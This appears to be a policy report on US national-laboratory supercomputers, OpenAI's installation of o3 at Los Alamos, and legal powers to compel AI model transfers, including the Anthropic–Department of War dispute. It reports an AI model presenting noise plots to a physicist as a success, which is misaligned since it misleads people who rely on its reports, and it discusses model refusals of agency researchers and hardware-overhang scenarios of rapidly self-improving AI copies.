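Take Venado, the Los Alamos machine on which OpenAI installed a model. The inputs are:

- *Parameters:* 2 trillion. This number is invented, because the leading companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models.
- *Bytes per parameter:* 1, which means that the laboratory stores each weight as an 8-bit number.
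- *Allowance for working memory:* 1.5. A model needs space for intermediate results and for the text it is working on. The right figure rises with the length of the text and the number of users, so 1.5 is only a reasonable guess.
- *Memory per chip:* 96 gigabytes, the fast memory on the standard Grace Hopper chip.

Two trillion parameters at one byte each take up 2,000 gigabytes, and multiplying by 1.5 gives 3,000. At 96 gigabytes per chip, one copy of the model needs 32 chips, so Venado's 2,560 chips could hold 80 copies.

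The conclusion holds even if the inputs are quite wrong. If the laboratory stored the weights at 16 bits, Venado could still hold about 40 copies. If the model had 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits, one copy would need 157 chips and Venado could hold 16 copies. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces computing, but the machine must still keep all the weights in memory.

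Lux could hold more copies because each of its chips has 288 gigabytes of memory. Each server's eight chips could hold the weights but not the full allowance, so each copy would need two servers. With just over 500 servers, Lux could run about 250 copies if it did nothing else.

Whether 80 copies is enough depends on who uses them. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who leads the Genesis Mission, plans to serve more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff at the national laboratories, according to MeriTalk. One copy can work on many requests at once. If a tenth of those people were running an AI agent at any moment, each of Venado's copies would handle 50 tasks, with about 20 gigabytes of working memory per task. That might be enough for short questions, but agents that read long documents or work for hours would soon strain it. For a small group of weapons designers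 or intelligence analysts, 80 copies would be plenty.

A laboratory would face other obstacles. Companies tune their software to particular chips, so a model that runs well on Amazon's or Google's own chips might need months of engineering before it ran well on AMD's. The laboratory's scientists would also lose whatever computing time the model used. These obstacles would cause delay or expense, but existing machines are large enough to run a hosted copy.

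### Training the next model

Training a model takes far more computing than running it. The time for one run is:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that it achieves in practice. Pilz and colleagues assume 40 per cent, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Their figures for Colossus give about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) operations a second for each Hopper chip at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's entries for planned machines imply about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for each Blackwell chip.

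The total number of operations is the least certain input. No reliable estimate exists for the closed models of 2026, so the figure used here, 5 × 10²⁶, is an assumption. It is plausible because the first Colossus could have completed a run of that size in about 73 days, so at least one company had the hardware for it by March 2025.

Venado's 2,560 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform about 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. At that rate, the run would take roughly 15 and a half years. Solstice's 100,000 faster chips would perform 10²⁰ useful operations a second and finish in 58 days.

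| Machine | Theoretical 16-bit operations per second | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Venado | 2.6 × 10¹⁸ | 15.5 years |
| Lux | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 4 years |
| Equinox (not yet confirmed as open) | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 19 months |
| El Capitan | 4.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |
| Solstice (planned) | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 58 days |

Lux's row uses an assumed 16-bit speed of half its published 8-bit speed, the usual ratio for such chips. Training partly at 8 bits would shorten all these times by at most half.

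El Capitan's 11 months is long but not out of the question, since the government could in principle give the whole machine to one training run in a national emergency. It would have to stop simulating nuclear weapons on the machine for most of a year, and the finished model would probably be behind the companies' newest ones.

These times also cover only the final run. Developers run many smaller experiments beforehand and need more computing afterwards for post-training. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company machines consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs required. A developer with only just enough chips for the final run would have to do its experiments elsewhere or run fewer of them.

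The computing used to train the largest models grew about 4.2 times a year between 2018 and 2024, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite. One more year of that growth would raise the total to 2.1 × 10²⁷ operations, and Solstice would need eight months instead of two for a training run of that size.

Better training methods, however, reduce the computation needed. If they keep improving at their past rate, a developer two years from now could match today's model with an eighth of the operations, which El Capitan could perform in about six weeks. A government willing to stay a couple of years behind could therefore train a useful model on machines it already has, provided it had people who knew the latest methods, most of whom work for the companies.

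Solstice is the only machine in the table that could plausibly train a frontier model, but it may be too small by the time it opens. If Argonne found its partners by the start of 2027, the 18-month first phase would last until the middle of 2028. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer will by then perform 3 × 10²¹ operations a second, about twelve times as many as Solstice. So far, growth appears slightly faster than they projected. They expected the leading machine to use 600 megawatts in June 2026, and New Carlisle had passed 1,000 by November. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

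### When software is the bottleneck

The calculations above are for a model and machines of known size. In 2010, when nobody knew how to build a very capable AI, Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered the more general question of how much spare hardware there would be when somebody did.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, responded to a popular argument that computers with the processing power of a human brain would soon be cheap, and that AI with human-level abilities would follow within about two decades. They doubted that good hardware would produce good software so reliably. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of their talk, notes that hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. Some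 ideas may take time because researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They will then have few chips left to run a second copy, and the AI's influence can grow only as fast as factories make more chips.

Now suppose software is the bottleneck, and chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while researchers search for a missing idea. When they find it, the world already has far more hardware than one AI needs, which Sandberg calls a "hardware overhang". Whoever has the software and the machines can immediately run many copies, or a few much faster. If those copies can do AI research, progress might suddenly become very rapid. Shulman and Sandberg concluded that a late breakthrough, after a long period of hardware growth, would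 be more abrupt and dangerous than an early one.

A large computer could therefore become much more valuable overnight because of a discovery made elsewhere. A laboratory that obtained the weights might go from having no advanced AI on Monday to having 80 copies on Tuesday. This gives a government some reason to build computers before it knows what it will run on them, and a strong reason to want a copy of any breakthrough model.

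But an overhang helps companies even more, because they have most of the chips. By the same formula, a company with 100,000 chips of 96 gigabytes could run over 3,000 copies of the model, compared with Venado's 80. A government that obtained the model would share in the sudden gain, but the company would still have about 40 times as many copies running. To get ahead of the company, officials would have to control how it used its own machines.

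It is unclear which of the two cases describes AI now. The computing used for the largest models has grown about as fast as the largest machines, which suggests that hardware has been an important constraint. But training a model takes so much more computing than running it that the company still gets something like an overhang. The chips that spend two months training a model can run thousands of copies of it once training ends. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case leaves this out because it assumes that the first AI will need almost all of its builders' computing to run. The overhang is smaller than a count of chips suggests, because the company would have to take many of those chips away from paying customers. A laboratory would likewise have to take machines away from simulations.

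### What the Genesis Mission is building

The Genesis Mission is the main American programme for expanding the state's AI computing. FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026) reports that Trump's November 2025 order required a first demonstration of the programme's research platform by mid-2026. Before that, the energy secretary had to produce a plan to protect its data from cyberattacks.

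The department first had to inventory its computers, datasets and models, according to Tom's Hardware. The order also calls for scientific foundation models (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks), trained on federal data, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. This work is very different from running a frontier company. A model that predicts how a fusion plasma behaves may need only a tiny fraction of the computing that a general-purpose model needs, so Lux could be adequate for Genesis but far too small to train a rival to the companies' best models.

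Gil distinguishes between the two kinds of machine. In an interview for POWER's *The Genesis Mission*, he described the platform as resting on high-precision computing, AI supercomputing and quantum computing. The department has long been a world leader in high-precision computing but is weak in AI supercomputing. In March 2026 Gil said, "We don't have enough AI compute in the federal government," and he said the same of universities. He was hoping for more money, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage, but the figures on ownership and machine size support him.

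Funding for the Genesis Mission has grown quickly. Soon after the launch, Gil told a congressional hearing that the first $320 million would help prepare the laboratories' data for AI and begin building core computing infrastructure. By July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios cited more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. The department chose its first 278 projects that month and had 297 by November. Companies have also promised tools and computing credits, which Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, values at $2.4 billion.

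Five billion dollars is a large sum for a science programme, but it is less than the hardware for the first Colossus cost, and it has to pay for research as well as computers. The programme's future is also uncertain. Gil told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026) that the effort would last only if Congress provided more money for research and passed a law establishing Genesis. In November, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Gil had rejected claims that his office was diverting other research funds to the programme.

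The department has therefore turned to private money for its larger machines, which affects how freely the state could use them. AMD paid part of the cost of Lux and can use about half of the machine's time. Argonne wants private investors to finance much of its 100,000-chip centre, and has invited outside organisations to reserve some of the capacity. Only one planned state machine could train a frontier model in a couple of months, and only if it worked on nothing else. Investors who had put in $6 billion would presumably want a contract that prevented the government from taking all of the machine's capacity.

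## How a model was installed at Los Alamos

Venado, the Los Alamos machine that can hold dozens of copies of a large model, has run one of OpenAI's models since 2025. This is the clearest public case of a company putting the secret weights of a leading model on a state supercomputer. As far as is publicly known, nobody compelled OpenAI to do it. Even though both sides were willing, about seven months passed between announcing the deal and announcing that the model was running on a classified network.

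### From the agreement to the first users

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025, at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), the company would install "o1 or another o-series model", one of its reasoning models. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, which together design and maintain America's nuclear weapons, would share it. Work on nuclear security would involve a "careful and selective review of use cases", and OpenAI researchers with security clearances would advise on safety.

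Microsoft's role is unclear, and the laboratory's announcements do not mention the company. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft, its preferred supplier of computing, and Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* reported that the two companies would deploy the model together. Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for customers in its own data centres, so its engineers may have helped adapt the software for Venado, but this is a guess.

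The laboratory wanted the deal to catch up in AI. Jason Pruet, who then ran its National Security AI Office, said the field's recent progress made him feel "like we're behind". In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), he called partnership with industry "the only possible path" because the companies were so far ahead and investing so much.

The weights arrived in May. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, whose reporter Joshua Keating visited the laboratory in January 2026, OpenAI brought them in locked metal briefcases with an armed escort. A few terabytes fit on drives that one person can carry, and drives don't need an internet connection. The model was o3, which OpenAI had released in April. The agreement named o1, but its loose wording let the laboratory take the better model.

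Venado also had to move to a classified network, and sources differ slightly on when it did. In its January announcement, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the machine would move. *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025), first published on 8 May, described the move as under way. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3 and had changed networks "earlier this year", while Vox dates the change to August. It probably happened in the summer. If Vox's order of events is right, the weights reached the laboratory before Venado joined the classified network.

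Researchers had been using Venado for open research, and Pruet said in March that the University of California and the University of Michigan were among the partners with access. Some of this research stopped when the machine changed networks. Vox gives that as a big reason for two new Los Alamos supercomputers, Mission and Vision, which the laboratory hoped to start using in summer 2026. In mid-July, however, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), the part of the Energy Department in charge of nuclear weapons, still described them as plans. Researchers who lost access to Venado have therefore probably waited at least a year for a replacement.

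### What the weapons laboratories do with it

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then its laboratories have relied on simulations, and on records of more than 1,000 earlier tests, to judge whether ageing weapons would still work. The August announcement said Venado would be used to study how plutonium ages and to guard against biological threats, among other things.

Staff type questions to the model at their desks, much as other people use ChatGPT. Officials would not let Keating try it. Mike Lang, then director of the National Security AI Office, told him that AI might help the laboratory find an explosive that does not go off when dropped, or make weapon parts cheaper and safer to manufacture. The laboratory has published no measurement of o3's contribution to these goals. There is better evidence that staff use the model. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance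 computing at Los Alamos, said demand was immediately overwhelming and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

Brian Spears, who directs AI work at Livermore, described a more ambitious use in OpenAI's *Using AI to Fast-Track Scientific Breakthroughs* (2025), a recorded discussion with the company's Kevin Weil. One AI agent suggests which simulations to run, others set them up and run them, and another analyses the results for a physicist. Spears was describing his laboratory's work in general, some of which may use models other than the copy on Venado. He also said that models were terrible at judging their own results. One had shown him plots that were just noise and presented them as a success. He spotted the mistake because he has spent his career on fusion, and he said that people always stay involved in the work.

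### The steps of an installation

The contract does not appear to be public, and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has described the security approval, the software work or the tests. The steps below therefore combine what is known about Venado with what any similar installation would need.

1. **Agreement.** The company and the laboratory settle who owns the weights, who may use them and for what, whether the laboratory may alter them, and when it must delete them. Either side can walk away. The laboratory's own rules can also slow things down. In OpenAI's *Building the Future of AI* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, complained of "lots and lots and lots of rules" about conflicts of interest and fairness between companies. A bad agreement may look fine until somebody wants to use the model for a purpose that it did not mention.

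2. **Security approval.** A government official has to accept the risk of running the system on a classified network, and can refuse or set conditions. Weights are awkward to approve because nobody can read them line by line as one might read ordinary software. The official would probably concentrate on what the surrounding software lets the model do, such as which files it can open. With three laboratories sharing one machine, a failure might show as an answer that draws on documents the user has no right to see.

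3. **Delivery.** The company copies the weights to drives and sends them under guard. It can stop the process here simply by keeping the drives. On arrival, engineers can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the file has changed, and compare it with the company's. A mismatch means a damaged or altered copy. A missing drive would be far worse. Once a drive has been connected to a classified machine, it normally cannot leave, so the company should not expect to get its drives back.

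4. **Fitting the serving software.** This software divides the weights among the chips and handles many users' requests at once. Venado's graphics chips are of a kind that AI companies use widely, which should have helped. Its main processors have a less common design, so some programs would have needed changes. A shortage of engineers from either side could delay this step, and failure would show as crashes or very slow answers. If the weights did arrive before Venado changed networks, OpenAI's engineers could have done much of the fitting under looser rules.

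5. **Testing.** Engineers put the same questions to the installed copy and the original, to check that the new machine has not made the answers worse. Scientists then try it on problems whose answers they already know. Either group can hold back the launch. The failure to worry about is a confident wrong answer on a subject that only a few dozen people understand, because it may not show at all until someone repeats the calculation by other means.

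6. **Cleared staff.** Somebody has to repair the system, and only the government can grant the clearances that let them do so. The company can send its own cleared engineers or train the laboratory's. If it has too few, a minor fault may last for weeks because the people who understand it are not allowed into the building.

7. **Updates.** To replace the model, the two sides must repeat the delivery and the tests, and perhaps the security approval as well. The company may decline to supply a new model, and the laboratory may decide that changing is too much trouble. This failure is easy to miss, since the old model goes on working.

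The weights arrived at Los Alamos more than three months after the agreement was announced, and the laboratory said the model was running roughly three months after that. It is not known which step took longest. The laboratories' directors tend to blame their own institutions for slow adoption of AI. At the 2026 event, Thom Mason of Los Alamos spoke of "tremendous bureaucratic impediments in terms of classification". Budil said her laboratory buys smart machines and then removes the parts that communicate, because it works in classified environments. Both were talking about AI generally, but Venado had to operate under similar rules.

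### What stayed with OpenAI

The briefcases held only the trained model. OpenAI kept the data, the training code and the chips. Its researchers did not move to a government site, though a few with clearances advise the laboratories. At least one official, Pruet, who had said Los Alamos was behind, later joined OpenAI.

The announcements don't give the laboratories any claim to OpenAI's next model. To get it, they would need a new delivery on terms the company accepts.

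The laboratory has o3's weights and the chips to retrain the model, but whether its contract allows this is not publicly known. Its scientists can do a lot without changing the weights. For example, they can give the model a secret report along with a question, and it will use the report in its answer. Retraining the model on secret material would build that material into the weights. The new weights would then presumably be classified, so OpenAI could not take them back for its own use. The laboratory would also have to repeat the retraining for every later model.

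Si Hammond, a programme director at the NNSA, says in Homeland Security News Wire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model* that the agency will need to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia adds that commercial models often give poor answers to the agency's specialised questions because they were not trained on the data.

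The three laboratories have therefore built their own prototype. Each trains the same model on its own secret data, which never leave the laboratory. They then exchange the updated weights, average them into a single model and begin another round. Even though all three are government laboratories, they needed a memorandum of understanding to share weights. The prototype shows that the method works, but not that the laboratories could train anything close to a frontier model. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026) proposes using data from weapons tests to build "frontier-class AI models". Los Alamos would have less reason to propose this if it were content with o3 and free to alter it, but it might want its own model anyway, so the proposal is only weak evidence about the contract.

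Other parts of the government have also had to ask OpenAI for changes. Biddle (2026) learned through a freedom-of-information lawsuit that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A model's refusals come partly from its training, so a customer who cannot retrain the model depends on the company to change them.

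### How a hosted copy ages

A model's weights do not degrade, so if o3 could summarise a report on plutonium in 2025, it can do so equally well in 2030. It still becomes outdated, because newer models overtake it and its weights contain nothing about events after its training. That missing knowledge matters less for plutonium than it would for computer security.

| Date | OpenAI's releases | Venado |
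|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 already available | OpenAI announces the agreement |
| April 2025 | o3 | |
| May 2025 | | The weights of o3 arrive |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Los Alamos announces that o3 is running |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Weil mentions "one of our frontier models" on Venado |
| April 2026 | | Vox names o3 as the installed model |
| August 2026 | | A laboratory fact sheet lists Venado but no OpenAI model |

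OpenAI released GPT-5 about three weeks before Los Alamos announced that Venado was running the company's "latest" reasoning model, so the copy was already out of date when the public heard about it. OpenAI has since released newer models than those in the table.

No public source mentions a newer model on Venado. Los Alamos publicised the first installation heavily, but it might not announce a replacement, which would be less newsworthy, and it has no duty to disclose what it runs on a classified network. If o3 is still there at the end of 2026, it will be 20 months old.

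Spears's experience suggests how much a year of AI progress can matter to a physicist. In late 2024 he asked an early version of o1 about a shock wave in a steel bar. It wrote the right kind of equations and recommended a simulation program from his own laboratory, but it could not run the program, and the graph it drew with text characters was slightly wrong. About a year later, a newer model wrote and ran code while they talked. It helped him find the best way to shape the boundary between hot and cold fusion fuel, and he estimated that they had done months of work in a few hours.

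Spears said he had become much better at using the models by then, and he was speaking at OpenAI's headquarters, so this is not a controlled comparison. Some of the gain came from letting the model run code, and a laboratory could build software that lets an older copy do the same. But that software would not make the older copy as good at physics as the newer model.

How old the copy is depends on two things: the delay between a model's release and its first use at the laboratory, and the interval between replacements. If both stay constant,

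average age = delay + half the interval between replacements

For o3, the delay was about four months. If the model were replaced once a year, the copy in use would be between four and sixteen months old, and ten months old on average. Later deliveries should be quicker because the contract and the approved system already exist. Cutting the delay to one month would lower the average age to seven months. Replacing the model every three months would lower it to five and a half, even with a four-month delay. A laboratory that wants an up-to-date copy would therefore probably benefit more from arranging frequent updates than from speeding up any one delivery.

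There are reasons not to update so often. Scientists who have spent months learning where a model goes wrong must start again with its successor, and people who certify nuclear weapons have good reason to be cautious. The laboratories can also avoid some of the loss from using an older model. Weil said they had access to all of OpenAI's public models as well as the copy on Venado, so scientists can use the newest model for unclassified problems and the older one only where secrecy requires it. This is least useful to scientists who work mostly on secret problems, the group for whom the laboratory moved Venado.

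### Looking for a second case

The public record contains one company, which installed one named model on one machine. No similar installation by another company, such as Anthropic, Google or xAI, seems to be publicly documented, though one could exist in secret.

Researchers at Argonne National Laboratory can also use models from Google, Meta and OpenAI on the laboratory's own computers, according to *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026). These models belong to the Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS families, whose weights the companies have published, so no company had to deliver secret weights to the laboratory. The service shows that a national laboratory can run large models for staff at several sites, but it is little evidence of whether companies would hand over their best models.

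OpenAI chose a different arrangement for its next big national-security customer, the Pentagon. In early 2026 it agreed to provide models for classified work, but only through the cloud, where it could keep running and updating its own safety software. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* reports that OpenAI said this made its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons easier to enforce. By the same reasoning, OpenAI has less power to enforce its terms on Venado, where it must rely on the contract and a few cleared staff. That may have been acceptable for three laboratories with fairly narrow uses, but a company that expects disputes over military use of its model has good reason to refuse the Venado arrangement.

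## Whether a government can compel a transfer

OpenAI voluntarily gave Los Alamos a copy of o3, but no American statute plainly allows the president to order an unwilling private company to hand over a model's weights. The Defense Production Act comes closest. In February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use it against Anthropic, but he never did, so no court has decided whether that use would have been lawful.

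### Priority orders and demands for information

Title I of the Act lets the president require businesses to put the government's orders ahead of their other work, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. Officials attach a priority rating to an order, and the supplier must normally accept it. Section 101 applies to anyone the president finds capable of performing the order. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities", and the Act defines materials to include products and some technical information.

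On a generous reading of their powers, officials could place a rated order for a copy of a model's weights, and pay for it. Commerce Department regulations, which officials could rewrite, would give the company two good grounds for refusing. A supplier may reject a rated order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. A company that had only ever sold access through an API could argue that it does not supply weights. A voluntary deal like the one at Los Alamos might weaken that argument in a later dispute, because the company would already have delivered a copy to a national laboratory.

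The Act more clearly covers services and machines. Officials could order ordinary use of a model, or direct scarce chips and data-centre time to a government project, though the president would have to make formal findings before controlling how a material is distributed across the whole civilian market. The government can place an order with a company but cannot use the Act to conscript its engineers, because section 101 excludes "contracts of employment". Wilful disobedience is a crime with a maximum fine of only $10,000, although executives might worry more about the maximum prison term of a year.

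Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information and inspect a company's records, "premises or property". President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of the largest models report on their training, their safety tests and who held the weights. Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025. An inspector might insist on seeing a model run but would struggle to justify keeping a copy, because inspections must help administer the Act itself.

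It is unclear whether Title I was still in force in December 2026. Congress had extended most of the Act only to 30 September, according to the research service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A bill then before Congress, which the service describes in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would add five years but put new conditions on the priority power. The Act also lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025, and agencies could not issue new rated contracts during that time. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* argues that they could still place orders under certain contracts that already had a rating. An AI company with no such contract therefore could not be given a priority order during a lapse. The power to demand information lasts longer, because section 705 keeps it in force for two years after the Act ends.

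### Emergency, secrecy and export powers

Other laws are better at stopping a company from doing something than at making it deliver a model.

Once the president declares an emergency over a threat from abroad, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him "direct and compel", or block, transfers of property in which a foreign country or citizen "has any interest". Officials might claim that a foreign investor's stake in an AI company is such an interest, and therefore lets them compel the company to transfer its weights to the government. But a separate clause on confiscation covers only the property of foreigners involved in hostilities or an attack against the United States. Congress would hardly have needed that clause if the president could already confiscate anything in which a foreigner had invested. The Act is more useful for freezing a company's dealings with foreign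 investors or customers.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the commissioner of patents can order that an invention "be kept secret" if publishing the patent might harm national security. The inventor may claim compensation. An order could stop a company from publishing a patent on a new training method, but companies keep weights as trade secrets and have no reason to put them in a patent application.

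Export controls have more force, as the June order about Fable 5 showed. Their main statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, has no expiry date. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export, so an order can affect a company's own researchers as well as its customers. Officials could use such an order to block access to the weights, but not to obtain them. If the company badly needed an export licence, officials might still get a copy by bargaining.

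Procurement law lets agencies exclude a supplier they consider a security risk. The threat of exclusion can make a supplier more cooperative, but actually excluding it is the opposite of a transfer, because the government gives up the product.

### Taking property, and the steel mills

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". Weights probably count as property, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets can. But the amendment only restricts takings and doesn't authorize the president to make them, so he needs a statute. The most useful one was Title II of the original Defense Production Act, which allowed the government to requisition property. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

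In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills without relying on a statute. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from "an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself", and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

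Courts now rely heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, weakest when he acted against its will, and uncertain when it had been silent. Lawyers for a president who seized a model would say that Congress has been silent about AI. The company's lawyers would reply that Congress let the relevant power expire in 1953. Letting a power expire is not quite the same as forbidding it, but a president who claimed the power anyway would have to explain why he still had it.

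One seizure law from that period is still in force. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act lets the president order articles that Congress has authorised "exclusively for the use of the armed forces", and take over the plant of a supplier who refuses. A general-purpose model with millions of customers does not fit that wording well. A version built only for the military would fit better, but a court would still have to accept that a file counts as an article and a data centre counts as a plant.

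Where a statute does authorise a taking, the owner usually cannot stop it and must sue for compensation afterwards. Courts generally award what the owner lost. A government that took only a copy of the model's weights would argue that it owed little, since the company could go on selling the model. The company would reply that much of the weights' value came from nobody else having them.

| Power | Weights | Machines | Staff | Service | Status in December 2026 |
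|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Arguable | Yes, through allocation | No | Yes | Unclear since 30 September |
| Information demands | Inspection at most | Inspection | Sworn testimony | No | Probably in force |
| Emergency economic powers | Can block foreign dealings | Can block foreign dealings | No | Can block foreign dealings | In force during a declared emergency |
| Invention secrecy | No | No | Silence about a patent application | No | In force |
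| Export controls | Can keep them from foreigners | Can block exports | Can keep foreign staff from the technology | Can cut off foreign users | In force |
| Procurement exclusion | No | No | No | Ends government purchases | In force, but see the Anthropic rulings |
| Taking with compensation | Only under a statute | Only under a statute | No | No | Narrow military statutes only |

### What the Department of War demanded

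The dispute with Anthropic tested some of these powers. The Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, began using the company's Claude models in 2024. It later adopted Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on emails and sworn statements from both sides.

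In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which barred the department from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control and that a mistake could be grave. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He did not claim a right to approve individual operations, and he offered to help the department change suppliers if it preferred.

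Officials thought that a supplier should not restrict lawful military action. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had proposed in December that the department call for permission when it needed an exception. An officer in battle could hardly wait for a company to answer. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular military operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats seemed inconsistent, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

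Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, over an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Both men expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months while it found a replacement, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful. This was the closest the government came to compelling a service. Neither man named a law that required Anthropic to continue, and since Amodei had already offered to help, no court had to decide whether such a law existed.

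### What the courts decided

On 3 March Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement laws, passed in 2010 and 2018. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic brought two cases.

The California court suspended the government's measures on 26 March and issued its final ruling on 27 August. It found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond. It also held that the 2010 law is aimed at adversaries who might secretly sabotage a system, which does not describe a company that argues openly about a contract. By then the government had conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

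One of Anthropic's claims, based on the steel seizure case, was that Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its technology. The judge found that the company had not shown this. The steel case was about seizing private mills, which is very different from a president telling his own agencies what to buy.

The federal appeals court in Washington took a different view of the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend that exclusion. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges' interference in military procurement during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion, two to one. The 2018 law covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*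 explains, so the majority required no hostile intent. The majority also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge would have required malice, as the 2010 law does.

The two courts also drew different conclusions from mostly the same incidents. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Washington judges relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer an agency's researchers, and that Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would break its terms. According to the California court, Claude refused because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. The court also found it undisputed that Amodei had told the department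 he had no objection to the operation. On these facts, the fear that Claude might fail in combat seems weakly supported, but the Washington court asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable.

In December 2026 the exclusion under the 2018 law was still in force, and the California injunction still blocked the other measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court does not appear to have decided yet. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

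### Whether the weights were at issue

Possession of the weights never seems to have been in dispute. Hegseth publicly demanded "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, and the California court mentions no request for custody of the model in its account of the negotiations.

The department already had much of the independence that a hosted copy would give it. Anthropic supplied Claude to the department or one of its main contractors, which then ran it on systems where Anthropic could not see the department's questions, alter the model or switch it off. The two restrictions existed only in the contract, so the department could have ignored them and Anthropic might never have known. Officials still wanted the legal right to use Claude without them, perhaps because the contractors running Claude had agreed to the restrictions and would not want a military programme to depend on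 breaching them.

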